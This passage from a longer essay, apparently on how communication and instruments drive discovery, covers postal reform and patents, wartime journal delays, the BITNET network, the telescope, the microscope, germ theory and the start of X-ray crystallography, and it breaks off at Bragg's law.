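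letter access of town n = Σ Aᵢ × dₙᵢ^(−γ) × cₙᵢ^(−η)

The sum runs over every other town i. A is the town's general tendency to receive letters, d is the cost of travelling there and c is the postage. The exponents γ and η measure how quickly correspondence falls as the costs of travel and postage rise. To estimate η, the researchers compared towns that were almost equally far from London but paid different postage because they lay just on either side of a distance at which the rate jumped. A 1% higher rate went with roughly 1.5% fewer letters, although this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 98 towns.

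The reform set the price of postage, c, to one penny everywhere, which improved letter access more in some towns than in others. Towns where access improved more went on to file more patents. An improvement one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between towns, added about 0.08 to 0.11 patents over the decade, or 2.2% to 3.3% of the earlier average. If the post had made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong up to about one time in ten. Other reasonable ways of measuring letter access gave effects up to about four times as large. The analysis leaves out London, which produced far more patents than any other place.

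### Science without foreign journals

The First World War provides a test in the opposite direction, because it disrupted the close international ties that scientists had built by 1914. It split them into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies and kept them out of most international conferences. The boycott weakened during the 1920s and officially ended in 1926.

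*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how much the First World War delayed journals, using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on them as they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still around 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists also met less often, holding 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

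References to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. Most scientists seem to have been unaware of the newer work, rather than refusing to cite it out of hostility, because citations to enemy papers from before the war did not drop in the same way.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and counting their papers in 160 leading journals. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups were in the same country during the same war, so a larger fall in the biochemists' papers would point to the loss of German research as the cause.

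The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had relied even more on the other camp, published 55% fewer papers than they would have if all their leading sources had been Italian. The best research mattered most. Output fell about twice as much for each percentage point of references that had gone to the enemy camp's top 1% of papers as for each point that had gone to its top 3%. The researchers ranked papers by citations up to the present day, so the top 1% proved important in the long run, whether or not scientists recognised this in 1913.

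Important discoveries declined along with ordinary papers. Scientists who had depended heavily on enemy research became less likely to produce work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, and the estimated fall was as large as their entire prewar chance of doing so. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, such as "isotope" or "hormone", in their paper titles.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but the results hold after allowing for deaths and for fighting on a country's own soil, and after leaving out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. Within the United States, the fields that depended on enemy research had been improving relative to others before 1914, so they were not already in decline.

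Two findings are harder to explain. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side should have suffered much less, and their estimated loss was about half as large, but the difference between the two groups is not statistically clear for the top 1% of research. The affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war. Perhaps they had fallen too far behind to recover quickly, or something else may have been holding back their fields.

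The study remains the strongest evidence that access to other people's results affects how much scientists discover. It doesn't isolate the effect of journals, because scientists lost conferences, visits and letters at the same time. It also doesn't show that better access would raise output by as much as losing access reduced it. A chemist who gets a German journal after 26 days instead of 500 can avoid repeating a year of other people's work, but getting it after 2 days instead of 26 would save much less.

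### BITNET

In May 1981 the City University of New York and Yale University connected their computers to start BITNET, an early academic network. It carried e-mail, files and mailing lists on thousands of topics, and by 1990 it linked 365 American universities. Sceptics often say the internet left scientific progress unchanged. Because universities joined BITNET in different years, researchers can directly test whether this early network had an effect.

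*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) examined papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. It covered every possible pair among 270 American universities and compared pairs that had both joined BITNET with pairs in which at least one had not. Once both universities in a pair were connected, they became roughly 40% to 50% more likely to publish a paper together in a given year.

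Middle-ranking universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranking ones. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide up a project. A well-funded laboratory could run an experiment on expensive equipment and send the data to a partner elsewhere for analysis. The effect on partnerships between middle- and top-ranking universities was largest when the two were close together, even though e-mail saves more time and money over long distances. People who can meet easily probably have more joint ideas to discuss by e-mail, in which case e-mail adds to meetings instead of replacing them.

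This design can show a change in partnerships but not in the amount of research. The seven journals did not publish more papers over time, so joint papers largely replaced papers from single universities.

Other research on BITNET did find more output. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010) studied 3,771 American life scientists over 25 years. Women, early- and mid-career scientists, and scientists at less prestigious institutions produced more research and worked with more new co-authors once their campus had access.

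*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that patenting also rose after universities joined the network. It compared areas around newly connected universities with areas whose universities joined later. Connection added about 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 residents, mostly from teams of inventors who had not worked together before. Company inventors without access to the network showed no such increase, so a local economic boom is an unlikely explanation. However, the average university patent became less important, as measured by citations from later patents, and the new patents resembled existing ones more closely.

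### More discoveries or different partners

Cheaper communication reliably changes whose work scientists use and whom they work with. The effect appears in citations after 1840, in joint papers after 1981, and in patents after a reform that improved American post offices in the late 19th century. Cities with reformed post offices were about 50% more likely to have joint patents, according to Quartz's *What a 19th century post office reform teaches us about urban innovation*.

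The effect on the number of discoveries is probably real but smaller, and the evidence for it is weaker. The Penny Post study finds a few per cent more patents but does not measure scientific output. The BITNET studies find more papers and patents, but the extra patents were less important on average. All these studies compare places or people, so part of a measured gain may be matched by losses elsewhere. For example, a middle-ranking university that gets more papers into a journal with limited space leaves less room for others.

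In the earlier model, journals and post are mainly work-speeding tools. They raise r, the share of remaining discoveries that researchers make each year, by sparing them repeated work and connecting people who each have part of an answer. The largest gains went to people who had been isolated: scientists in distant towns, researchers at less prestigious universities and inventors outside big cities. BITNET's effect on patents came entirely from universities in non-urban areas.

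If these tools help by relieving isolation, their benefits should shrink as more people become connected. Wernsdorf and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of company inventors in later years, which found that basic internet access did not affect the inventors' productivity. They suggest that BITNET reduced the cost of communication more than the later internet did. This would help explain why the sceptics see no jump in scientific progress when the web arrived in the 1990s, since hundreds of American universities had already been using e-mail for years.

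Scientists still have trouble finding the work that matters most to them. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to access is now picking out the best research from the millions of papers published each year, a problem that cheaper communication makes worse by adding more papers.

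## The telescope

The telescope let people see new objects, whereas print, journals and the post helped scholars share what they already knew. Dutch lens makers applied for patents on a spyglass in October 1608, and by the end of 1610 people with improved versions had found moons around Jupiter, mountains on the Moon and phases of Venus. Because astronomers dated their finds, anyone can count the series of discoveries made with the telescope.

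### How a telescope extends sight

A telescope collects more light than the eye can, which makes faint objects visible, and it magnifies, which separates objects that look like one. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A higher number means a fainter object, and each step of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. The light collected grows with the area of the opening, so

gain in faintest visible magnitude = 5 × log₁₀(aperture / pupil)

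The pupil opens to about 7 mm in the dark, so a 26 mm aperture collects about 14 times as much light, a gain of about 2.8 magnitudes. Galileo probably had a smaller aperture. One of his surviving telescopes has a front lens 37 mm wide but a working aperture of only 15 mm, according to IMSS's *Galileo's telescope*, a museum catalogue entry. That aperture gains 1.7 magnitudes. Lens makers could not yet shape the outer part of a lens well, so covering it sharpened the image but blocked about five-sixths of the light.

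The formula is only a rough guide. The naked eye can see stars to about magnitude 6, so the formula would put Galileo's limit near 7.7. But *A quantitative analysis of Galilei's observations of Jupiter satellites* (Longhin, 2025) matched one of Galileo's sketches to stars as faint as 8.8. Magnification also darkens the background sky, which probably explains part of the difference.

A telescope's magnification equals the focal length of its front lens divided by that of its eyepiece. Ordinary spectacle lenses gave about 3×. Galileo reached 9× by August 1609 and 21× by the end of November, according to *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope* (Zik and Hon, 2013). Most historians think he did this by systematic trial and error. Zik and Hon argue that he must have had a theory, because his 9× telescope needed an eyepiece nearly three times as strong as any standard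 spectacle lens. Good glass was scarce. Galileo reported that only a few of 60 lenses were usable, according to *Characterization of the stabilized nulling interferometry testbed PERSÉE* (2026), which includes a history of early telescopes.

### What observers found from 1609 to 1612

Galileo drew the Moon between 30 November and 17 December 1609 and concluded from the shadows that it had mountains. On 7 January 1610 he saw three small stars in a line beside Jupiter. The next night Jupiter seemed to have passed them in the wrong direction, and on 10 January one had vanished and the other two were on the opposite side. He soon saw a fourth and concluded that all four were moons. He kept sketching them until the start of March, and his book was at the printer's by the middle of the month.

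In July 1610 Galileo saw what looked like ears or handles on Saturn, and that autumn he followed the phases of Venus. Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc in France saw the Orion Nebula in 1610, and Johann Baptist Cysat found it independently a year later. Thomas Harriot in England drew sunspots in December 1610, and Johannes Fabricius published the first book on them in 1611.

Most of these discoveries were impossible with the naked eye, however carefully people looked. The eye can separate points about one arcminute apart, a sixtieth of a degree, and Venus never looks much wider than that, so its phases can't be seen without a telescope. Jupiter's moons are less clear-cut. They would be just bright enough to see without Jupiter's glare, and a few people have claimed to glimpse one, but nobody could have tracked four of them with the naked eye. Longhin estimates that Galileo's telescope could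 separate two moons about 15 to 17 arcseconds apart, roughly four times finer than the eye can. Sunspots are the exception, since Chinese astronomers had recorded large ones without a telescope for many centuries.

The discovery of Jupiter's moons required a telescope, but without Galileo it might have come only months later. The German astronomer Simon Marius later claimed to have recorded the moons on 8 January 1610, one day after Galileo. Other telescopes good enough to show them were not available in Europe before September 1610, according to *Did Simon Marius observe Jupiter's satellites on January 8, 1610?* (2020).

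### Disputed sightings and Kepler's laws

Many people who looked through early telescopes saw nothing convincing. In April 1610 Galileo took his to Bologna to show Jupiter's moons to his rival Giovanni Magini and more than twenty other learned men, and Magini wrote that none of them saw the moons clearly. Longhin built a replica and found Magini's account easy to believe. The replica shows a patch of sky about half as wide as the Moon, Jupiter drifts out of view in under a minute, and observers can lose it if their eye touches the telescope. Some philosophers rejected the sightings altogether, as a 1611 letter quoted in *A Sharper Image* (2020) shows. Better instruments settled the matter fairly quickly, and by the end of 1610 Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen the moons.

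The sceptics had some reason to distrust the instrument, though. Galileo measured the apparent sizes of stars to within about 2 arcseconds, but *On the Accuracy of Galileo's Observations* (2008) explains that he was measuring a blur that the telescope produced. Saturn's apparent handles puzzled astronomers for more than 40 years, until Huygens worked out that they were a ring.

Another objection is that one of the greatest advances in astronomy was made without a telescope. In 1609, Johannes Kepler published his first two laws of planetary motion: planets move in ellipses, and the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He derived them from about 20 years of positions that Tycho Brahe had measured with the naked eye and large, precise instruments.

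Astronomers could still make discoveries by patiently measuring the positions of planets, which were visible without a telescope. The telescope mattered for things that nobody could see without it. It also revealed a second system that follows Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Longhin shows that Galileo's 1610 sketches are accurate enough to confirm the same relation for Jupiter's moons, although Galileo could not yet tell which moon was which from night to night.

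### Moons in bursts

The moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus are a good test of the telescope's effect because each is a distinct object with a discovery date.

| Moons | Found | Discoverer | Approximate magnitude | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of Jupiter | 1610 | Galileo | 5–6 | Lens telescope, about 20× |
| Titan (Saturn) | 1655 | Huygens | 8 | Longer telescope with better lenses, 40–50× |
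| Iapetus, Rhea, Tethys, Dione (Saturn) | 1671–84 | Cassini | 10–12 | Very long lens telescopes |
| Titania, Oberon (Uranus) | 1787 | Herschel | 14 | 47 cm mirror |
| Enceladus, Mimas (Saturn) | 1789 | Herschel | 12–13 | Mirrors up to 1.2 m |

Astronomers found four moons in 1610, none for the next 44 years, five between 1655 and 1684, none for a century, and then four in under three years. Each burst followed a better instrument, and the moons were found almost in order from brightest to faintest. Herschel's last two are brighter than the pair before them but were harder to see because they orbit close to Saturn's bright rings.

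The first pause ended when Huygens and his brother learned to grind better lenses. A simple lens blurs the image because it focuses each colour at a slightly different distance. Makers found that a longer focal length reduced the blur. Giovanni Domenico Cassini, working in Paris, used lenses by the Roman maker Giuseppe Campani, and by 1684 some had focal lengths of more than 30 metres, which was nearly the limit for a usable telescope.

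A mirror avoids the colour problem completely. Newton built a reflecting telescope in 1668, according to Museo Galileo, but finding new moons with one also required the craft of casting and polishing large metal mirrors, which tarnished quickly and reflected only part of the light. Herschel, a professional musician, taught himself to make them. By the formula above, a 47 cm mirror gains about 9 magnitudes over the eye, which brings objects of magnitude 14 within reach even after those losses. Herschel finished a telescope with a mirror of that size in 1783 and used it to find his first moons, two that orbit Uranus, in 1787. That was 119 years after Newton's reflector but only four years after the first mirror that was good enough.

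This series doesn't need a comparison group like the ones in the studies of printing and post, because astronomers had watched the sky for thousands of years before 1610 without establishing that any other planet had a moon. But the series includes only 13 moons, and we have no record of how many hours astronomers spent searching during the pauses. Nobody could look for the moons of Uranus until Herschel discovered the planet in 1781. Astronomers also didn't always recognize what they saw. Galileo plotted Neptune around the end of 1612 but took it for a star, and astronomers did not discover the planet until 1846.

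### Harwit's 43 phenomena

In his 1981 book *Cosmic Discovery*, the astronomer Martin Harwit looked for the same pattern across all of astronomy. He listed 43 kinds of phenomena, counting all moons as one entry. He chose those that were prominent in textbooks, reference works and conferences, and dated each by its first unambiguous published report. He dated moons to 1610 and rings to 1655, and the next entry did not come until 1754. Twenty-eight of the 43 date from 1903 or later.

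Harwit found that most of the major astronomical discoveries made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of the required technique's introduction into astronomy, and that none used an instrument more than 25 years old. Later writers often leave out the dates. *Big and Small* (Ekers 2009), for example, gives the five-year finding as a general rule, although the finding rests on the 14 phenomena discovered in that period. Harwit also started from discoveries and traced them back to instruments. A new instrument that found nothing would not appear in his data, so his study can't show how often new instruments lead to discoveries.

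Harwit thought that an instrument stays useful after saturation, but mostly for analysing what astronomers already know about. His rule of thumb in *The Prospects of Large Surveys in Astronomy* (Harwit, 1997) was that new phenomena turn up when a technique beats the previous best by a factor of a thousand or more, or reaches a new range of wavelengths. In *Serendipity in Astronomy* (Fabian, 2009), the X-ray astronomer Andrew Fabian puts the threshold at a factor of about three. Galileo's telescope supports the lower figure, since Harwit himself estimated that it improved on the eye's sharpness and light-gathering by only about ten times.

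About half of the discoveries before 1954 came from people who had not trained as astronomers. After the Second World War, physicists made two-thirds of the major observational discoveries with less than a third of the workforce, so they made at least four times as many per head as everyone else. They had often built their own instruments and understood them well enough to tell a real signal from a fault.

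### Radio, X-rays and repeated images

For three centuries telescopes showed astronomers only visible light and wavelengths close to it. In 1933 Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported that some of the interference on transatlantic telephone calls came from the Milky Way. His employer gave him little support to pursue the finding. Radio astronomy grew quickly after 1945, when scientists who had worked on wartime radar began using their skills and equipment to study the sky. They and their successors found galaxies that emit enormous amounts of radio energy, then quasars (1963), the faint microwave glow left over from the early universe (1965) and pulsars (1967).

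Several of these discoveries could have come earlier. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009) reports a colleague's view that the physicist Robert Dicke could have detected the microwave glow in 1946 with a simple instrument he had already built. George Gamow predicted the glow at about that time, but the people with suitable equipment did not know of the prediction or had forgotten it. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the glow 19 years later while trying to remove noise from an antenna. The tool was ready but its users lacked a reason to look, which makes this case a serious exception to the five-year pattern.

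X-ray astronomy needed rockets because the atmosphere absorbs X-rays from space. Astronomers had calculated that the equipment of the time could not detect X-rays from stars other than the Sun. On 18 June 1962 Riccardo Giacconi's team launched a rocket to look for X-rays reflected off the Moon, and in one short flight found a powerful source in another direction. The source, Scorpius X-1, is a collapsed star pulling in gas from a companion, and even a better optical telescope could not have detected its X-rays.

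Some newer instruments are designed to detect change over time, which Fabian calls the least explored part of astronomy. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is meant to photograph the whole visible sky every few days. By the time it released its first images in June 2025, about ten hours of observing had revealed 2,104 previously unknown asteroids. All other telescopes together were finding about 20,000 a year. So far the observatory has mainly sped up existing work, since astronomers already knew how to find asteroids. But Harwit argued in 1997 that studying a thousand or a million times as many objects could also reveal phenomena too rare for anyone to have noticed.

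### How many phenomena remain

To estimate how many phenomena astronomers have yet to find, Harwit counted how many they had discovered independently with two quite different kinds of instrument. *The Growth of Astrophysical Understanding* (Harwit, 2003) describes the approach, in which these repeat finds play the part of duplicate baseball cards. When every phenomenon is equally easy to find and the finds are independent, the statistics of random events give

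number unfound ≈ (number found one way)² / (2 × number found two ways)

If astronomers had found 36 of the 43 phenomena in one way and 7 in two, the formula would give about 93 undiscovered phenomena, for a total of 136. If the split were 33 and 10, the total would be 97, so reclassifying three phenomena would lower the estimated total by almost 40.

Published accounts disagree on Harwit's estimates of the total number of phenomena. In *The cosmic toolkit for all possible observations*, a review of Harwit's last book on the subject, Vanderburgh (2021) reports that Harwit estimated 130 in 1981, when astronomers knew of 43, and 90 in 2021, when they knew of 60. Moran gives roughly 100 for both dates. Vanderburgh's figures are probably better because they give each estimate separately and fit Harwit's 2003 statement that astronomers had seen perhaps 30% or 40% of the total. By these figures,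 astronomers knew a third of the phenomena in 1981 and two-thirds in 2021, but most of that increase comes from the lower total, not from new discoveries.

Vanderburgh doubts Harwit's statistics and the idea of a "major phenomenon". Assuming that all phenomena are equally easy to find also biases the estimate downwards, because the hardest ones are missing from the list and seldom turn up twice. Fabian expects important discoveries to continue well into the future, and objects that Harwit gives every phenomenon equal weight. Fabian jokes that dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the universe's matter, might come in 42 varieties. If each counted as a phenomenon, Harwit's list would grow from 60 to 102, past his limit of 90.

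## The microscope

The telescope led to major discoveries within months, but the microscope took far longer to change science. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in the Dutch city of Delft, described bacteria in a letter of October 1676. Biologists first proposed that all plants and animals consist of cells in 1838–39, about 160 years later. In 1876, 200 years after Leeuwenhoek's letter, the German physician Robert Koch proved that a particular bacterium causes a particular disease.

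### What Hooke and Leeuwenhoek saw

In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke published detailed drawings of fleas, a fly's eye and other small things. His compound microscope, in which one lens forms an image and another enlarges it, magnified up to about 50 times. He saw rows of empty boxes in a slice of cork and called them "cells" after the small rooms of a monastery. The boxes were the walls of dead plant cells, and Hooke did not suggest that animals had anything similar.

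Leeuwenhoek used a single tiny lens mounted between two metal plates. In 1674 he found swimming creatures in cloudy lake water, and two years later he found much smaller ones in water he had soaked peppercorns in. He judged that 100 of the smallest, laid end to end, would not reach across a grain of sand, and that 80 such grains made an inch. Each creature was therefore at most about 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, the size of bacteria.

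The Royal Society asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to repeat the observation, and he failed. Lane (2015) recounts in *The unseen world* that Hooke succeeded on his third attempt, in 1677. Some later scientists doubted that such a simple instrument could show bacteria, but Robertson (2023) reports in *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023* filming bacteria through replicas of it.

### Colour fringes and blur

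Like early telescopes, microscopes had chromatic aberration, a colour blur that gave their images coloured edges. They also had spherical aberration, a blur that arises because light passing through the edge of a lens focuses closer to the lens than light passing through the middle. In a compound microscope, the second lens enlarges the faults of the first. Makers could cover the outer part of the lens, as Galileo did with his telescope, but that darkened the image and hid fine detail.

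These faults misled people who studied tissues. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all animal tissues consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology* (Bracegirdle, 1977) attributes the globules entirely to Milne-Edwards's lenses. The anatomist Xavier Bichat, who founded the study of tissues, distrusted microscopes so much that he never used one.

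Telescope makers had solved the colour problem by 1760 with the achromatic lens, which joins a convex lens of crown glass to a concave lens of flint glass. Flint glass spreads colours strongly for the amount it bends light, so the concave lens can cancel the colour fringes without cancelling all the focusing. Microscopes needed much smaller lenses, which were harder to shape. By 1824 a Paris maker was stacking several small achromatic lenses together, but the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that above 200× they performed no better than older lenses without colour correction.

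Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who worked on microscopes in his spare time, worked out how to combine achromatic lenses. His *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses* (1830) showed that an achromatic lens has two points on its axis from which light passes through without spherical blur. Lister put the specimen at one of the front lens's two points, then placed the next lens so that the light reaching it seemed to come from one of its own. Each added lens increased the magnification without bringing the blur back, and makers could follow a rule instead of using trial and error.

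In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin used one of Lister's improved microscopes to show that muscle consists of fibres, not globules. Good microscopes were widely on sale by 1840. Matthias Schleiden argued in 1838 that plants consist of cells, and Theodor Schwann extended the idea to animals a year later.

The Whipple Museum's *The Problems with Lenses, and the 19th-century Solution* cautions that the direct effect of better lenses on discovery is unclear, although the timing suggests that they led to cell theory. Schwann recognised animal cells largely by their nuclei, and the botanist Robert Brown, who named the nucleus in 1831, did much of his work with single lenses. Bracegirdle also examined the one lens that survives from the microscope Lister had in 1826. It has the same arrangement as a lens a Dutch amateur made in about 1791, yet it is good enough to show that muscle is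 fibrous. Lister probably had stronger lenses that are now lost. Even so, poor lenses probably account for only some decades of the delay to cell theory.

They explain even less of the delay before germ theory, because a single lens avoids much of the trouble and Leeuwenhoek had already seen bacteria through one.

### Secrecy and the eighteenth century

Leeuwenhoek never explained his methods, which made it harder for others to check his claims, and he told the philosopher Leibniz that he saw little use in training young people to grind lenses. But Hooke had published instructions for making a powerful single lens in 1665, and he described his own methods in full in 1678. *Neutron tomography of Van Leeuwenhoek's microscopes* (Cocquyt, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) looked inside two of Leeuwenhoek's instruments and found no unknown technology. According to Scientific American, one of his most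 powerful lenses was of a type that Hooke had described.

Rivals therefore had a recipe, but few wanted to use it. Single lenses strained Hooke's eyes. In a 1692 lecture quoted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke*, he complained that Leeuwenhoek was almost the only serious user of the microscope left. He said his colleagues thought the subject was exhausted and saw no money in it.

*The quest for the invisible* (Ratcliff, 2009) challenges historians' long-held view that the following century was a period of stagnation, in which wealthy amateurs used microscopes as toys. Ratcliff searched library catalogues and 100 scientific periodicals of the time, which contained many papers that historians had never discussed. Ratcliff argues that naturalists in the early 1700s deliberately turned from the tiniest creatures to insects and seeds, because observers could agree more easily about larger objects.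 Craftsmen made each microscope by hand and only one person could look through it at a time, so observers could not be sure they were seeing the same thing.

In the 1740s, Abraham Trembley's experiments on the freshwater polyp, an animal that regrows after being cut up, renewed interest in microscopic life. Otto Friedrich Müller later worked out how to describe and classify microscopic species so that other naturalists could recognise them.

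Access to instruments was another obstacle. The Italian physician Antonio Vallisneri did not believe that sperm cells existed until 1713, when he saw them through a microscope lent by a British traveller. Ratcliff and Generali (2007), in *Writing the history of "microscopy" in the twenty-first century*, conclude that such problems, and the lack of standard instruments, were greater obstacles than colour fringes.

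Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, tested antique microscopes on bacteria and found that some from the eighteenth century could show them. Stronger lenses did not always help. In the 1770s, William Hewson correctly described red blood cells as discs, using weaker lenses than a rival who had called them spheres.

These historians make a good case that microscopy did not stagnate, but cell theory and proof that a microbe causes a human disease still took a long time to arrive. Eighteenth-century observers described many new organisms and structures without reaching either. If their microscopes could already show bacteria, the instruments can't have been the main reason the proof about disease took so long.

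### Sightings without a theory

Leeuwenhoek did not think his little animals caused disease. Robertson describes a 1722 letter in which Leeuwenhoek rejected the idea for smallpox, although others had already proposed it. In the 1780s the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits saw tiny creatures in material from plague patients but was not certain that they caused it. Most physicians blamed disease on bad air or an imbalance in the body, so they could easily see a microbe in a sick person as a result of the illness.

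Even with microscopes and a good theory, researchers took decades to prove that a particular bacterium caused a disease. The anatomist Jakob Henle, who later taught Koch, argued in 1840 that living agents cause contagious diseases. The Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini saw the cholera bacterium in 1854, but according to the Robert Koch Institute, Koch did not know of this work when he identified the bacterium 30 years later. For anthrax, a disease of sheep and cattle that also kills people, *The making of a controversy* dates the first sighting of the bacterium to 1849 and the evidence that it always accompanies the disease to 1863, 13 years before Koch's proof. During those years researchers had the lenses and the hypothesis, but no way to separate the bacterium from everything else in an animal's blood.

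### Abbe's limit

In the 1870s the physicist Ernst Abbe, who worked for the microscope maker Carl Zeiss, showed that even a perfect lens cannot separate details that are too close together. The smallest distance it can resolve is

d = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It equals the refractive index of the material in front of the lens multiplied by the sine of half the cone's angle. In air it cannot exceed 1. A drop of oil between the specimen and the lens raises it to about 1.4, because light then passes into the lens without bending away. For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre),

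d = 550 / (2 × 1.4) ≈ 200 nm

Bracegirdle measured a numerical aperture of 0.16 for Lister's surviving lens, which gives a resolution limit of about 1,700 nm. That is enough to show muscle fibres, but most bacteria would appear as specks at best. Anthrax bacteria are about 1,000 nm wide and several times as long, so a moderately good lens shows them. Tuberculosis bacteria are only 200 to 500 nm wide and are visible only with a lens close to the limit of light microscopy. Most viruses, such as the polio virus at about 30 nm across, are too small for any ordinary light microscope.

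### Koch's methods

Koch began his anthrax work as a country doctor, in a laboratory behind a curtain in his consulting room. He grew the bacteria in drops of cattle blood or eye fluid and watched them form long-lived spores. He also showed that mice caught anthrax only from material that contained living bacteria or spores.

The biography *Koch, Heinrich Hermann Robert* describes the techniques Koch added next. In 1877 he published a way to dry bacteria onto glass, colour them with synthetic dyes and photograph them. Unstained bacteria are nearly transparent, so dyes made them much easier to see. In 1878 he found bacteria smaller than those of anthrax by using Zeiss's new oil-immersion lens and Abbe's condenser, which concentrates light on the specimen.

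Koch's most important advance, in 1881, was a way to separate different kinds of bacteria. A sample from a patient usually contains several kinds, which stay mixed in a liquid. Koch spread them on solid gelatin, where each cell stayed in place and multiplied into a visible colony. A researcher could then grow one colony as a pure culture and inject it into an animal to test whether that kind of bacterium caused the disease. Koch's laboratory soon adopted agar, a seaweed jelly that, unlike gelatin, stays solid at body temperature.

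Koch needed almost all of these methods for tuberculosis. He found a dye that the waxy bacteria would retain and grew them on heated blood serum, where colonies took more than a week to appear. He then used the cultures to give animals the disease. He announced the result in March 1882, after about six months' work.

The table lists the main disease-causing bacteria that researchers first grew and linked to a disease between 1876 and 1900.

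| Disease | First clear sighting | Grown and linked to the disease | Who grew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 1849 | 1876 | Koch |
| Tuberculosis | 1882 | 1882 | Koch |
| Glanders (mainly in horses) | 1882 | 1882 | Löffler and Schütz |
| Typhoid | 1880 | 1884 | Gaffky |
| Cholera | 1854 | 1884 | Koch |
| Diphtheria | 1883 | 1884 | Löffler |
| Gonorrhoea | 1879 | 1885 | Bumm |
| Pneumonia | 1881 | 1886 | Fraenkel |
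| Meningitis | 1884 | 1887 | Weichselbaum |
| Malta fever | 1886 | 1887 | Bruce |
| Tetanus | 1884 | 1889 | Kitasato |
| Plague | 1894 | 1894 | Yersin and Kitasato |
| Botulism | 1897 | 1897 | Van Ermengem |
| Dysentery | 1898 | 1898 | Shiga |

Only one of the 14 came before solid cultures. Ten followed from 1882 to 1889, and then three in the next eleven years, apparently because most of the bacteria that were easy to grow had already been found. Doctors noticed the change at the time. In October 1882 a lecturer in Chicago counted two well-known diseases with a proven microbial cause, according to the minutes in *Chicago Pathological Society*. An 1890 notice for a textbook, *An Encyclopedia of Practical Medicine, Based on Bacteriology, Etc*, listed at least 16. Some of those were wrong, including a "bacillus" of malaria, which is caused by a parasite that isn't a bacterium.

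Culture methods probably contributed more to this burst than lenses did. Researchers had seen nine of the 14 bacteria before anyone grew them and linked them to a disease, and they had seen the anthrax and cholera bacteria with lenses from the 1840s and 1850s. But several of the sightings around 1880 depended on new lenses and dyes, which arrived within five years of solid cultures, so nobody can divide the credit exactly. Culture was also not always essential. Gerhard Armauer Hansen saw the leprosy bacterium in 1873, and scientists accept it as the cause although they still cannot grow it on a laboratory plate.

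By 1676, the microscope had raised S, the pool of reachable discoveries in the earlier model. But r, the share of that pool that researchers found each year, stayed close to zero for germ theory until they had the complements.

### Viruses and the electron microscope

Koch's methods failed for smallpox, measles, polio and many other diseases. In the 1890s Dmitri Ivanovsky and Martinus Beijerinck found that sap from diseased tobacco plants stayed infectious after passing through filters that trapped bacteria. Scientists therefore knew that something smaller than bacteria caused disease, but they could not see it.

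In 1931 Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope in Berlin. It focuses a beam of electrons with magnets. Electrons accelerated through 100,000 volts have a wavelength of about 0.004 nm, more than 100,000 times shorter than that of green light. Magnetic lenses have strong spherical aberration, so they can use only a narrow cone of electrons, with a numerical aperture of around 0.01. Abbe's formula gives a resolution limit of about 0.2 nm for that aperture. The first instruments had much poorer resolution, but by 1939 researchers had photographed the tobacco virus as thin rods.

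The electron microscope was a domain-opening tool because no light microscope of the time could show those rods. It later revealed much of the machinery inside cells and, with better detectors and computing, the shapes of individual proteins. Its lag was much shorter than the light microscope's, partly because scientists already had a theory of infection and were looking for viruses.

Even so, many virus discoveries depended on culture, as discoveries of bacteria had. Viruses multiply only inside living cells, and in 1949 John Enders and colleagues grew polio virus in human tissue from outside the nervous system. Researchers used similar cultures to isolate many more viruses in the 1950s, including measles. The electron microscope was most useful for viruses that nobody could grow. In 1972 Albert Kapikian used one to find norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea, in a stool sample,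 more than 40 years before laboratories could culture it reliably.

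## X-ray crystallography

A light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 200 nm, and neighbouring atoms in a molecule are roughly a thousand times closer than that. X-rays have short enough wavelengths, but nobody could make a lens to focus them into an image of atoms. Crystallographers shine X-rays through a crystal, record the pattern of scattered rays and calculate where the atoms are. The method worked on table salt about a year after physicists discovered that crystals diffract X-rays, but took nearly half a century to work on proteins.

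### Bragg's law

A crystal is the same group of atoms repeated in a regular pattern. The German physicist Max von Laue reasoned that this pattern would scatter X-rays in particular directions if their wavelength was similar to the distance between the layers of atoms. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping confirmed this in 1912 with a crystal of copper sulphate, according to *Crystallography and Its Impact on Carbonic Anhydrase Research*.

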